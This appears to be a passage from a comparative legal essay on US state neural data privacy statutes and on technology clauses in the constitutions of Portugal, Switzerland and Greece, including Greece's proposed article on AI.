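Montana's *SB 163* (2025) protects "neurotechnology data" from both the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes the "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act*, the version that the Senate first passed in January 2025 had a simpler definition, so the House apparently added the exclusion when it amended the bill.

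*Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) reports that Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only information from measuring activity in the central nervous system. A related bill from the same year, LegiPlex's *Substitute Bill No. 1356*, had used the wording "central or peripheral". Connecticut's definition doesn't mention inferences from other signals, but an explicit exclusion is hardly necessary, because signals such as a heartbeat don't measure the brain or spinal cord.

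Vermont copied Connecticut's definition in 2026. The table includes the consent rules and penalties from the older laws that these states amended.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central | Central |
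| Inferences from non-neural signals | Not mentioned | Excluded | Physical effects of neural activity excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Permission | Consent before processing | None needed to collect, but people can limit some uses | Express consent, and more for sharing, research, marketing and sale | Consent to process and to sell | Consent to process and to sell |
| Enforcer | Attorney general and district attorneys | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
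| Highest penalty per violation | $20,000 | $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional | $2,500 plus damages | $5,000 if wilful | $10,000 |

### Why the definitions diverged

State neural data laws differ mostly because legislators chose different existing laws to amend and bargained over the details, not because the states began with different theories of the brain. Montana's legislative findings repeat Colorado's almost word for word, and the Neurorights Foundation supported bills in several states.

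Colorado's privacy act already protected biometric data used to identify people, which makes an identification condition for neural data less surprising. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law, whereas Colorado and California amended general consumer privacy laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Business groups pressed Vermont to align its law with its neighbours' laws, and the result closely follows Connecticut's, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026).

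Every definition in the table covers a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but after two years of lawmaking, legislators still disagree on whether a signal from a nerve in the wrist is neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* found that some of the 2026 bills counted information derived from behaviour as neural data, while others excluded it. One Virginia bill would have classified neural data as biometric data.

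This is a good reason not to put such a definition in a constitution yet. If Colorado had put its 2024 text in its constitution, removing the identification condition would have required a special majority, over the opposition of an industry that liked it. An ordinary bill could remove it now, though Colorado seems not to have passed one. So far the improvement has come from later states choosing other wording, which does not help people in Colorado.

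### What a company has to do

Vermont Legislature's *House Proposal of Amendment* requires a clear affirmative act for consent. Clicking "accept" on broad terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that manipulate people's choices. The Chilean Supreme Court had to rely on a statute on medical research to reach a similar result against Emotiv, while a Vermont judge could reach it from the bill's definition of consent alone.

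Vermont requires consent, and the processing must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which the company collected the data. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a guide to the statute by the law firm Cooley, discusses the hard case of a company that collects brain data to run a focus-training app and then uses the data to train the app's AI model. It concludes that this use is arguably necessary. It is more doubtful whether a company could list advertising as a purpose at the outset and then call advertising necessary. Like Chile's clause, the statute has vague terms, but Vermont's attorney general must publish guidance on it, and no one has that duty for Chile's clause.

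Montana's consent rules are the most detailed. A company needs separate consent to give the data to a third party, which it must name, and further consent to sell the data or use them for marketing. It cannot pass the data to an employer or to a health or life insurer without express consent. Police need a warrant or an investigative subpoena to search a company's database. Chile's clause leaves these kinds of questions to a later statute.

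California gives the weakest protection at the moment of collection. A company covered by the state's privacy act can collect neural data without consent, as long as it gives notice. People can then tell the company to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if it collects the information to infer characteristics about them. A meditation app that calculates how calm its users are presumably does, so the right should apply.

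California's act is harder to weaken than an ordinary statute. Voters approved the current version as Proposition 24 in 2020, and the legislature can amend it by majority vote only to further its purposes, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Adding neural data easily met that requirement, but a bill to remove them might not, since it is hard to see how less protection would further the purposes of a privacy law. The act is therefore mildly entrenched, though legislators can still add detail.

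### Vermont's list of rights and Delaware's inferences

In 2026 Vermont also put a provision much like Chile's clause into an ordinary statute. Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, "recognizes" six neurological rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorized access to or manipulation of a person's brain activity. The act imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. It directs an advisory council on AI to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

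Cooley writes that the original version of H.814 had enforceable privacy standards for neural data and prohibited devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. An earlier survey, Cooley (2026), reports that the original bill would also have let people sue. Legislators removed all of these provisions, then passed the general privacy law a month later. A statute can therefore be as hard to use as a constitutional declaration. H.814 is weaker than Chile's clause in one respect, because Vermonters have no equivalent of the protection action to test it.

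Delaware's law, which the governor signed on 2 September 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, goes further on inferred data than the other five. It adds neural data to the types of sensitive data that require consent. It also treats inferences from other data as sensitive if companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). If an app guesses from someone's sleep and heart rate that they have depression, the guess should count as sensitive because Delaware's list includes health conditions. A bare stress score probably would not, because stress is not a diagnosis.

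Delaware also limits what people can agree to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product the customer requested. The company must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep the record for five years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* that the "strictly necessary" standard was complex and burdensome because a company would have to consider every way of providing its product. That may be true, but the rule does address Mantegna's worry about tick-box consent.

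### One headset in six states

Suppose a small company sells an EEG headset like Emotiv's Insight online and has 2,000 customers in each of the six states. It earns $10 million a year and doesn't sell data. The headset's recordings are, or very probably are, neural data under all six states' laws, but in December 2026 only Connecticut's law clearly applies to the company.

Colorado's privacy act covers companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data. California's covers companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. The headset company meets none of these thresholds.

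Montana has no size threshold, but its 2025 act appears to contain a drafting mistake. The duties fall on an "entity", a term still defined to cover only organizations that offer genetic testing or handle genetic data, and a headset maker does neither. A judge might read the term more broadly because the legislature obviously meant to regulate neurotechnology, but a company facing penalties would insist on the literal text. The legislature could correct the definition in a single line, but it normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its next regular opportunity is in 2027.

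Vermont's law will apply from 2028, and only to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers or pass one of two other thresholds. The 3,000-consumer threshold is fairly high for a headset company, since it equals about one in every 215 Vermonters, though Cooley calls it low. Delaware's threshold will be 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 if the company gets more than a fifth of its revenue from selling data. Connecticut removed its minimum for companies that handle sensitive data (Covington, 2025), so its attorney general could act against a headset company over a single customer's recording.

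Large companies meet most of these thresholds, so whether a statute covers their products depends more on its definitions. Meta's wristband records electrical signals from muscles, which are controlled by nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The Colorado and California statutes probably cover it, although Meta could argue that it measures muscle activity rather than nerve activity. In Montana, the company could point to the exclusion of "motor activity", and a user could answer that the band records an electrical signal rather than a movement. Connecticut's definition excludes the wristband, and Vermont's will too. A customer who uses the band in the same way could therefore gain or lose protection by crossing a state line.

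### Neural data at work

Most of these laws don't protect Ana, the call centre employee with the headset. Vermont's definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees, and the Colorado and Connecticut laws have similar exclusions. California's privacy act does cover employees, which matters because employers are among the likely buyers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes growing interest in using neural data to measure workers' attention.

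California went beyond requiring consent on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 along with other AI bills. The law prohibits employers from using AI tools that monitor an individual employee's emotional state or collect neural data, with an exception for safety and a penalty for each violation, as HR Dive reports. It defines neural data the same way as the privacy act. Merchant (2026) writes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that the ban also covers predictions of workers' emotional states.

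Under the bill, Ana's employer could not collect her recordings in California. The bill's ban on monitoring emotions does not depend on a brain signal, so it could also protect Bruno, with his watch, and Carla, whose messages the software analyses, if a court treated stress as an emotional state and the employer could not rely on the safety exception. The bill shows that legislators can regulate a particular signal and a harmful use in the same law without deciding whether a heartbeat is neural data.

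Unions had a large part in this. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labor leaders sought nine AI bills and told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them. Nicolle Pillion, a worker Johnson interviewed, answers patients' calls, and her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Her complaint does not involve neurotechnology. Organized workers with an immediate grievance probably did more for the ban than fear of mind-reading would have.

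### The enforcement record

There seems to have been no public enforcement action over neural data under any of these laws by December 2026, although regulators do not publish every complaint or warning letter. No headset maker seems to have publicly credited one of the laws for a change in its privacy policy. Chile's clause is ahead on enforcement, since the country has one judgment against a company.

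The comparison favours Chile less than it seems to, partly because the American laws are new. Colorado's provisions have been in force for a little over two years and Connecticut's for five months, and two of the six laws have not yet taken effect. Regulators also enforce the privacy laws that these statutes amended. In 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violating people's privacy rights. An official who wanted to pursue a headset company would have investigators, a scale of fines and experience from such cases.

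In most of these states, someone whose recording a company sells without consent can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the privacy law. California allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. According to Cooley, Vermont's legislature left open the possibility of allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general lacks the resources to enforce the law. Girardi could go straight to court, but a Coloradan in his position would have to wait for an official to act.

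### The MIND Act and federal pre-emption

People in the other 44 states rely mainly on general rules. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including a company's misuse of neural data, but only case by case, and it does not regulate medical devices.

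Three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, announced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data and related data, such as heart rate and eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The FTC would then recommend rules to Congress. A study is a sensible first step when six states define neural data differently, but it would give headset users no new rights. The bill does not seem to have received a vote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

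The bigger threat to the state laws is pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal statute overrides state law where Congress intends it to. The proposed SECURE Data Act would stop states from enacting stronger privacy protections than its own, according to EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supported Delaware's bill, calls the override extraordinarily broad. The proposal had not become law by early November and will also lapse in January unless Congress acts, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

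Federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order alone cannot overturn a state statute. Assembly Bill 1883 seems more vulnerable to these efforts than the neural data definitions, because it explicitly restricts AI tools, while they concern what companies do with recordings.

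Putting neural data protections in state constitutions would not shield them from pre-emption, because federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes. Colorado could have put its neural data rule in its constitution, where its legislature could not repeal it on its own, and Congress could still have overridden it. Congress could displace all six state statutes with one law, while repealing them at state level would take six legislatures.

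A federal neural data law would not have to leave people worse off. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as it did with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Even a law that replaced state rules could help someone who buys a headset in Texas, if it required consent for neural data and gave the FTC money to enforce it. People in Connecticut would lose the most from a weak law of this kind, because their state's rules already apply to the smallest headset makers.

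## Technology clauses in the constitutions of Portugal, Switzerland and Greece

Portugal, Switzerland and Greece have put rules about technology in their constitutions, where corrections take longer than in ordinary law, such as an American state's definition of neural data. Portugal's rules on computers date from 1976, and its parliament has rewritten them three times. Swiss voters changed a rule on embryos in 2015, 23 years after adopting it. Greece added data protection to its constitution in 2001 and is now partway through adding a clause on AI.

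### Portugal's article on computers

Portugal's Constituent Assembly approved the constitution on 2 April 1976, two years after soldiers overthrew a dictatorship whose secret police had kept files on its opponents. Article 35 of the original text, Assembleia Constituinte's *Constituição da República Portuguesa* (1976), had three short paragraphs on the use of computers. It let citizens find out what "mechanographic records" contained about them and have mistakes corrected. It banned the use of computers to process data on political convictions, religious faith or private life, except for statistics that identified no one. It also barred the state from giving citizens a single national number.

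"Mechanographic" refers to the punched-card machines that offices used before computers. The word was already old-fashioned in 1976, and an official who read it literally could have argued that the right to see one's records did not extend to a magnetic disk. By 1989 Portugal's parliament had replaced it with "computerised files or records". The outdated word probably did little harm, because the drafters' meaning was clear.

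Portugal's ban on processing sensitive data was a bigger problem because its wording was clear. Read literally, it stopped a hospital from keeping a patient's history on a computer, even if the patient wanted it there. In 1982 parliament added party and trade union membership to the list of sensitive data, so a union could not have computerised its own membership list. The 1982 text in Leiden University's *Portugal* still has only one exception, for anonymous statistics. The 1997 text, also published by Leiden University, adds two more, for processing with the person's express consent and for processing with legal authorisation that includes guarantees against discrimination.

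Portugal took 21 years to add an exception for consent, and by then it had little choice. A 1995 European directive on data protection allowed companies and public bodies to process sensitive data with explicit consent, and required member states to adapt their laws by October 1998.

| | 1976 | 1982 | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data on computers | Only anonymous statistics | Only anonymous statistics, with a longer list of sensitive data | Same | Also with express consent or legal authorisation |
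| Sending personal data abroad | Not mentioned | Banned, with exceptions by statute | Left to statute | Left to statute |
| Defining personal data | Not mentioned | Left to statute | Left to statute, with rules on databases | Left to statute, with an independent authority |
| Single national number | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Portugal's 1982 constitutional ban on sending personal data abroad lasted only seven years. The country joined the European Communities in 1986, and banks and airlines in a common market have to exchange customers' details. In 1989 parliament amended the constitution to leave the subject to ordinary law.

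Portugal could make these corrections partly because its constitution allows for regular revision. Two thirds of the deputies can revise the text once five years have passed since the last ordinary revision, so the parties expect to reopen it periodically. They changed article 35 as part of much larger packages, and the 1989 package is better known for opening the way to privatisation. The same corrections would have taken longer in a country where politicians rarely reopen the constitution.

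### Nine years without a statute

The 1982 revision also required parliament to define personal data by statute, but parliament did not. In February 1989 the Constitutional Court ruled that this omission breached the constitution (ruling 182/89). Without a definition, nobody could say which files were covered by the ban on third-party access to personal files, so nobody could rely on it.

The court could only notify parliament, which passed the statute in April 1991, nine years after the instruction and two years after the ruling. Two months later Portugal signed up to the Schengen agreement on open borders, which required its members to have data protection laws, so the ruling may not have been the main reason parliament acted. The regulator set up by the 1991 law did not start work until 1994.

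Portugal therefore waited for its statute much as Chile is waiting now. The statute eventually passed, which offers Chileans some encouragement. But Portugal's parliament was under pressure from a court and from European partners, and Chile's Congress faces pressure from neither.

### The single national number

Portugal has never changed its constitutional ban on a single national number for each citizen. The ban was a response to Law 2/73, which the dictatorship passed in 1973 to create a national identification register that would give each citizen one number for use throughout the administration. Public bodies then kept separate paper files and punched cards, and a shared number was the easiest way to combine what the police, the tax office and a hospital knew about a person.

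The state later designed its digital identity system to comply with the ban. Law 7/2007 created the citizen card, which replaced the identity card and the separate tax, health and social security cards. It carries a different number for each of these systems. Since 2014 people have also been able to log in to public services with a mobile phone number, a PIN and a temporary code. The agencies keep their own databases and exchange information through a shared platform.

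Portugal's 1976 constitution banned a single national number for citizens because its drafters feared that files on a person would be linked. It is still possible to link files and build a profile of someone without such a number. The tax number comes closest to a universal identifier, because shops, banks and electricity companies all ask for it, and software can also match records by name and date of birth. In 1997, as linking was becoming easier, parliament loosened the constitution's direct rules on linking and left the conditions to statute.

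Portugal's ban on a single national number still has some practical value. It forced the designers of the citizen card to keep the systems apart, so someone who steals a health number cannot automatically use it to find the same person's tax records. Chileans give the same national number to the tax office, their bank and often the pharmacy. The ban has also caused little difficulty, because engineers found a way to provide convenient services without breaking it.

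### An old article in a new dispute

Article 35 still limits modern laws. In April 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down rules that required telecommunications companies to keep everyone's call and location data for a year in case the police needed them (ruling 268/2022). The court relied partly on the article's right of citizens to access data about themselves. The rules had not required companies to store the data within the European Union, and the judges reasoned that people could not effectively control data held beyond the reach of an independent regulator.

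Portugal's parliament passed a replacement, which the court also rejected in December 2023, and a narrower law followed in 2024. Nobody in 1976 had imagined a phone that records where its owner sleeps. The right to know what information others hold about you survived because it describes a relationship between a person and a record-keeper, so it applies to both punched cards and location logs. International IDEA's *Rights in the Digital Age* (2025), a poster by an intergovernmental organisation that advises on constitutions, presents this constitutional paragraph as a model for other countries.

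Portugal addressed AI in a statute, its 2021 charter of digital rights (Law 27/2021). The charter requires anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions that significantly affect people to tell those people, and it allows the decisions to be appealed and audited. It also contained rules on disinformation that critics said would lead to censorship, and parliament repealed most of them in August 2022, a little over a year after passing them. If those rules had been in the constitution, repealing them would have required the votes of two thirds of the deputies, and parliament would probably have had to wait for the next general revision.

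### Switzerland's limit on embryos

Swiss voters added an article on reproductive medicine and gene technology to the federal constitution on 17 May 1992, with almost 74% in favour. The article began with a popular initiative from the consumer magazine *Beobachter*, which wanted protection against abuses of the new techniques. Parliament wrote a counterproposal, and the campaigners withdrew their own text. The provision became Article 119 in the revised constitution, in force since 2000.

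Article 119 of the Swiss constitution begins with the general principle that people are protected against misuse of reproductive medicine and gene technology. It then sets specific rules, including bans on cloning, surrogate motherhood and changes to the genes of eggs, sperm and embryos. One rule limited in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, by letting them develop only as many eggs into embryos "as can be implanted immediately" in the woman.

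Voters approved this limit to prevent spare embryos, which someone would have to freeze, destroy or give to researchers. But the limit also rested on the assumption that doctors had no good reason to create an embryo they were not about to implant. Doctors in London had already disproved this in 1990, when they reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos before implantation, a method that lets parents with a serious inherited disease avoid passing it on.

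In such a test, a laboratory removes one or more cells from an embryo a few days old and checks them for the harmful gene. Suppose a man has Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that each of his children has a 50% chance of inheriting. The Swiss statute allowed at most three embryos per treatment cycle, and many embryos stop growing within days. If only one of the couple's three embryos developed well enough to implant, there was a 50% chance that it carried the gene, which would leave them with no embryo to use. Doctors also could not freeze embryos while waiting for the result.

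The ban on the test was in the Reproductive Medicine Act, in force since 2001, not in the constitution. Parliament could have repealed the ban with an ordinary law, but few couples would have benefited as long as the constitution limited the number of embryos.

### Twelve years from motion to treatment

In 2005 the Swiss parliament told the government to prepare a law permitting the test. The government's first draft, in 2009, did not change the constitution and kept the limit on embryos. Doctors and others replied that this would make the test almost useless. The government then drafted a constitutional amendment and sent it to parliament in 2013.

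Voters approved the amendment with 61.9% on 14 June 2015, as did a majority of the cantons, which any change to the constitution also requires. The amendment allows doctors to develop as many embryos "as are necessary for medically assisted reproduction". Opponents then collected enough signatures to force a vote on the new statute, which passed with 62.4% on 5 June 2016. Testing became legal on 1 September 2017, more than two years after the constitutional vote.

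Couples therefore waited about twelve years after parliament first asked for the change. The constitution caused only part of the delay, since the statutory ban also had to go and opponents would have forced a vote on any law. If the 2009 draft had been workable, it might have passed and survived a referendum by 2012 or 2013, so the clause probably added four or five years to the wait. Those who could afford it went abroad for treatment. Others risked a pregnancy and had the foetus tested. Swiss law allowed this, and it also allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks. Supporters of the change found it odd that a woman could end a pregnancy because of a disease but could not have embryos tested for it beforehand.

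Many Swiss people saw the delay as democratic control working properly. The numerical limit on embryos was a moral choice made by a large majority. The Evangelical People's Party and some disability organisations feared that testing would lead to selecting embryos for an ever longer list of reasons, and that society would come to see people with disabilities as avoidable. Defenders of the delay thought such a question should not depend on what fertility doctors find convenient. The vote also produced a public debate and gave the result a legitimacy that a quiet change in the law would have lacked.

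The 2016 vote on embryo testing weakens this otherwise strong argument. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures are enough to force a popular vote on a new statute, so opponents could have put embryo testing to the voters even if the constitution had never mentioned it. The constitutional rule added a second national vote, which also required a majority of cantons. The argument would carry more weight in a country without referendums on ordinary laws, where entrenching such a limit would give people a say they otherwise lacked.

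The embryo limit in article 119 needed correction because the drafters had tied it to a step in a medical procedure, while the article's general principle has never needed correction. The new wording ties the limit to a purpose, and the statute sets the number at twelve per cycle. Parliament can raise that number without amending the constitution, although opponents could still call a referendum.

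Two Swiss bans show how much depends on whether drafters put a rule in the constitution or in a statute. Switzerland forbids egg donation only by statute, and in January 2025 the government announced that it would legalise the practice by amending that statute. Donating a spare embryo raises similar questions for the child, who also would not be genetically related to the woman giving birth. But article 119 of the constitution forbids embryo donation, so legalising it would require another national vote.

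### Digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel

Two Swiss cantons have added a right to digital integrity to their constitutions. The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* describes digital integrity as a person's undisturbed existence in the digital world, which the state should protect as it does physical and mental integrity. Like Chile's clause, the right places a new interest alongside the integrity of body and mind, but it doesn't mention any organ or signal.

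In Geneva, the Liberals made the proposal. They planned a popular initiative in 2020, then chose to go through the cantonal parliament. According to Zuber-Roy, who wrote the human rights committee's report, the committee studied the bill of 28 April 2021 in three video meetings. The cantonal parliament passed it in September 2022. On 18 June 2023, 94.21% of voters approved it (Zermatten 2024, *Announcing Edgelands' Intercity Digital Pop-up Dialogue*).

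Article 21A of the Geneva constitution gives everyone the right to safeguard their digital integrity. This includes protection against abusive processing of data about one's digital life, security in the digital space, a life offline, and the right to be forgotten. The canton may only have personal data processed abroad if the protection there is adequate. It must also support Swiss digital sovereignty and help people who struggle with digital services.

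Neuchâtel's voters adopted the right to digital integrity in November 2024, also with more than 90% in favour. According to Swissinfo, almost all political parties in both cantons supported it. The only party in Neuchâtel to oppose the text was the Federal Democratic Union, a small Christian conservative party, though its president told the newspaper *Arcinfo* that he did not oppose better protection online. Before the vote, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*, supporters wanted the canton to keep offering a human contact person in its administration and to teach people to use new technology, and they wanted workers to have the right to disconnect outside working hours.

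Geneva's article does not include a right not to be judged by a machine. The Pirate Party, which campaigns on digital rights, included one in an initiative it filed in Zurich in 2024, along with a right not to be monitored, measured and analysed. Taken literally, a right not to be judged by a machine would stop a school from using software to mark a multiple-choice test. Federal data protection law has a narrower rule. Since September 2023, a company that lets software alone make a decision with significant consequences must generally tell the person affected, who can ask for a human to review it. That law covers private companies and federal bodies but not cantonal offices, so a cantonal right could make a difference there.

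The same division of powers limits Geneva's right to digital integrity. Federal law governs contracts and private companies' use of data, so article 21A, like Rio Grande do Sul's amendment, is of little use against a headset maker. Residents have a better chance against the canton. If Geneva stopped accepting paper tax returns, a resident without a computer could argue that he has a right to a life offline. A judge would find that claim easier to interpret than one based on a phrase such as "security in the digital space".

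No reported judgment seems to have depended on either canton's article, and no statute seems to exist mainly to implement one. Both rights are recent, and cantonal officials may be considering them when they design services, which would leave little trace. But majorities above 90% also suggest that few voters expected the right to burden them.

In March 2024, voters in Valais rejected a complete draft constitution that included a right to digital integrity, but the draft failed for other reasons. The result is therefore little evidence of their views on digital integrity, just as the Chilean votes of 2022 and 2023 are little evidence of Chileans' views on protecting brain activity.

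The idea has done worse at federal level. Samuel Bendahan, a Social Democrat in the national parliament, proposed adding digital integrity to the right to physical and mental integrity in article 10 of the federal constitution. His text, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Bendahan Parliamentary Initiative (22.479)*, justified the change by pointing to the internet, social networks and AI. The committee majority thought the effect would be mostly symbolic. The National Council, the larger chamber, rejected the proposal on 11 December 2023. The roll call in Swiss Parliament's *Das Recht auf digitale Unversehrtheit in die Verfassung aufnehmen* (2023) shows mainly the right and centre on one side and the left, Greens and Green Liberals on the other. Chile's digital integrity bill at least pairs the phrase with duties for platforms.

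### Greece's articles of 2001

In April 2001, Greece added two articles on information to its constitution. Article 9A gives everyone the right to protection from the collection, processing and use of their personal data, "especially by electronic means", as specified by law. It also requires an independent authority to ensure that protection. Article 5A gives everyone the right to take part in the "Information Society" and obliges the state to make electronic information easier to access, produce and exchange.

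The term "Information Society" was fashionable in European policy documents of the 1990s, but few people use it today. Lawyers can still read it as referring to the internet, so Greece has not needed to amend the clause. Article 9A has aged even better, because its phrase "especially by electronic means" covers almost any computer and leaves room for paper files. A Greek headset user could invoke it for a brain recording, and Carla, the call centre worker in Santiago, could have used it for her chat messages if she worked in Athens.

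Greece created its data protection authority by Law 2472/1997, before the constitution required one, so the drafters in 2001 knew what such a body did and what it needed. The authority now mostly applies European data protection law, but the constitution protects its independence, and an ordinary majority cannot remove that protection. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, 20 million euros. In 2024 it fined the migration ministry 175,000 euros over two systems used to monitor people in refugee camps, one of which analysed camera footage with algorithms. Chile's clause gives no agency similar powers.

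Constitutional protection also made it hard to appoint members to Greece's data protection authority. The 2001 text required four fifths of a committee of senior members of Parliament to approve appointments to such bodies. The parties often could not agree, so members stayed on after their terms had ended. In 2019 Parliament lowered the requirement to three fifths. Chile's Senate may face the same deadlock over appointments to the board of the country's data agency.

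### The Greek proposal on AI

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented a new revision in May 2026. The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026) reports that he justified the AI clause by the need to look after the world today's children will live in. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the governing New Democracy party, described the changes as a long-term guardrail. ENIKOS's *Επιτροπή Αναθεώρησης Συντάγματος* (2026) reports that he said in committee in June that Greece should become the first country to adopt "digital constitutionalism".

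Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) prints the proposed text of a new article 5B for the Greek constitution. In translation, its only provision is that artificial intelligence "must serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so that its risks are reduced and its advantages are used. Like the opening of Chile's 2021 clause, it places a duty on something nobody can sue. It is weaker than Chile's clause in that it does not require Parliament to pass a law. The only interest it names that a court could easily apply is individual freedom, which article 5 already protects.

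Konstantinos Komaitis, a researcher on digital governance at the Atlantic Council, had warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI would be a symbolic gesture. He wanted the constitution to limit the state's own use of automated systems, for example to decide who gets welfare. Under his proposal, people could challenge such decisions, officials would remain responsible for them, and independent bodies would audit the systems. Komaitis also wanted a duty to prevent discrimination, and he wanted humans to have the final say in decisions with life-altering consequences. The proposed article contains none of these duties.

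A Greek mother might lose a housing benefit because software wrongly marks her application as suspicious. Under Komaitis's version, she could demand an explanation and a review by an official. Under article 5B, she could argue that the software did not serve her freedom, and the ministry could reply that catching fraud serves the prosperity of society. She would do better with article 20, which already gives people the right to a hearing before the administration acts against them, or with data protection law. Law 4961/2022, an ordinary statute, also requires public bodies to assess the impact of algorithms before using them.

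The clause could even help the ministry. It ends by favouring the use of AI's advantages, and a government could cite those words to defend the camera system in the refugee camps. A judge would probably not give them much weight, but a clause meant to restrain the ministry should not give it an argument.

Prokopis Pavlopoulos, a former president of Greece and professor of law, objected that the revision as a whole suffered from a "syndrome" of redundancy (ENIKOS's *Παυλόπουλος* (2026)). This criticism seems fair for the AI clause. Greek judges can already interpret older rights with AI in mind, although the clause's defenders can say that it would give them an explicit basis for doing so. The data protection authority also fined a ministry over algorithmic surveillance without the clause.

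### 161 votes in favour, and an election to come

Article 110 of the Greek constitution requires two successive parliaments to approve a revision. The first votes twice, at least a month apart, on which provisions need revising. After an election, the new parliament decides the final wording. A proposal needs at least 180 of the 300 votes in one of the two parliaments and an absolute majority in the other.

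| Vote on article 5B | In favour | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 161 | 94 | 39 |
| September 2026 | 161 | 95 | 37 |

The votes in favour on 27 July came from New Democracy and some independents (Αργείτη 2026, *Ολοκληρώθηκε η πρώτη ψηφοφορία για τη Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*). The result on 16 September was almost the same. No proposal reached 180 votes, so all of them will need 180 in the next parliament (Μανούρα 2026, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*).

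The opposition parties withheld their support mainly to keep bargaining power, according to ENIKOS's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). If a provision gets 180 votes now, whoever wins a simple majority at the next election can decide its final wording, and no opposition party wants to give New Democracy that power. Voting "present" means taking no position for now, and Skai.gr interprets those votes as a sign that the parties could agree later. Article 5B would have had 198 votes if everyone who voted "present" in September had supported it.

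The two-parliament procedure gives Greeks an election in which to consider the revision, but they may not consider AI much. Παλληκάρης (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, complained that the debate on the AI article was rushed and that hardly anyone noticed it. The clause is one of 33 proposals, and the parties care far more about others, such as those on private universities and the prosecution of ministers. Euro2day's *New Democracy's proposal for the constitutional revision submitted to Parliament* quotes Mitsotakis's goal of having a modern constitution by 2030, the bicentenary of the Greek state.

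The next parliament can still improve the wording, because the first parliament decides only which provisions to revise, not their final text. The opposition could ask for duties like those Komaitis describes in return for its votes. Greece cannot start another revision until five years after this one ends, so any mistake in article 5B would stay in the constitution for at least that long.

As of December 2026, the proposal is on hold until after the election. Government spokesman Pavlos Marinakis said the election would take place in 2027, from May onwards, though some New Democracy politicians want it sooner (Έθνος's *Οι επικρατέστερες ημερομηνίες για κάλπες, τα εκλογικά σενάρια που κλείνει η κυβέρνηση* (2026)). Until the new parliament votes, Greeks are protected by the 2001 articles, the European rules and the 2022 statute.

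## Constitution or statute: the four tests applied

Greece's 2001 constitutional article on personal data requires an independent authority, which has since fined a ministry. A proposed article on AI would add one sentence about freedom and prosperity to the same constitution. Both articles would have the same legal rank, so rank explains only part of what a rule does. The table compares nine rules, six of them constitutional, on vagueness, enforceability, durability and early technical assumptions.

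| Rule | Vagueness | Enforceability | Durability | Early technical assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 clause (constitution) | High | One judgment, which ordered a deletion already granted on other grounds | Unchanged since 2021, though the 2022 draft constitution left it out | Threats to the mind come through brain signals |
| Chile, Law 21.719 on personal data (statute) | Moderate, since it does not name neural data | Agency and large fines, from October 2027 | Postponed before it took effect | Few |
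| Rio Grande do Sul, "mental integrity" (state constitution) | High | Reaches the state, hardly any companies | Unchanged since 2023 | None |
| Six US states, neural data (statutes) | Low to moderate, with conflicting definitions | Regulators and fines, but no public case yet | Later majorities or the US Congress can override them | Some depend on identification or on the central nervous system |
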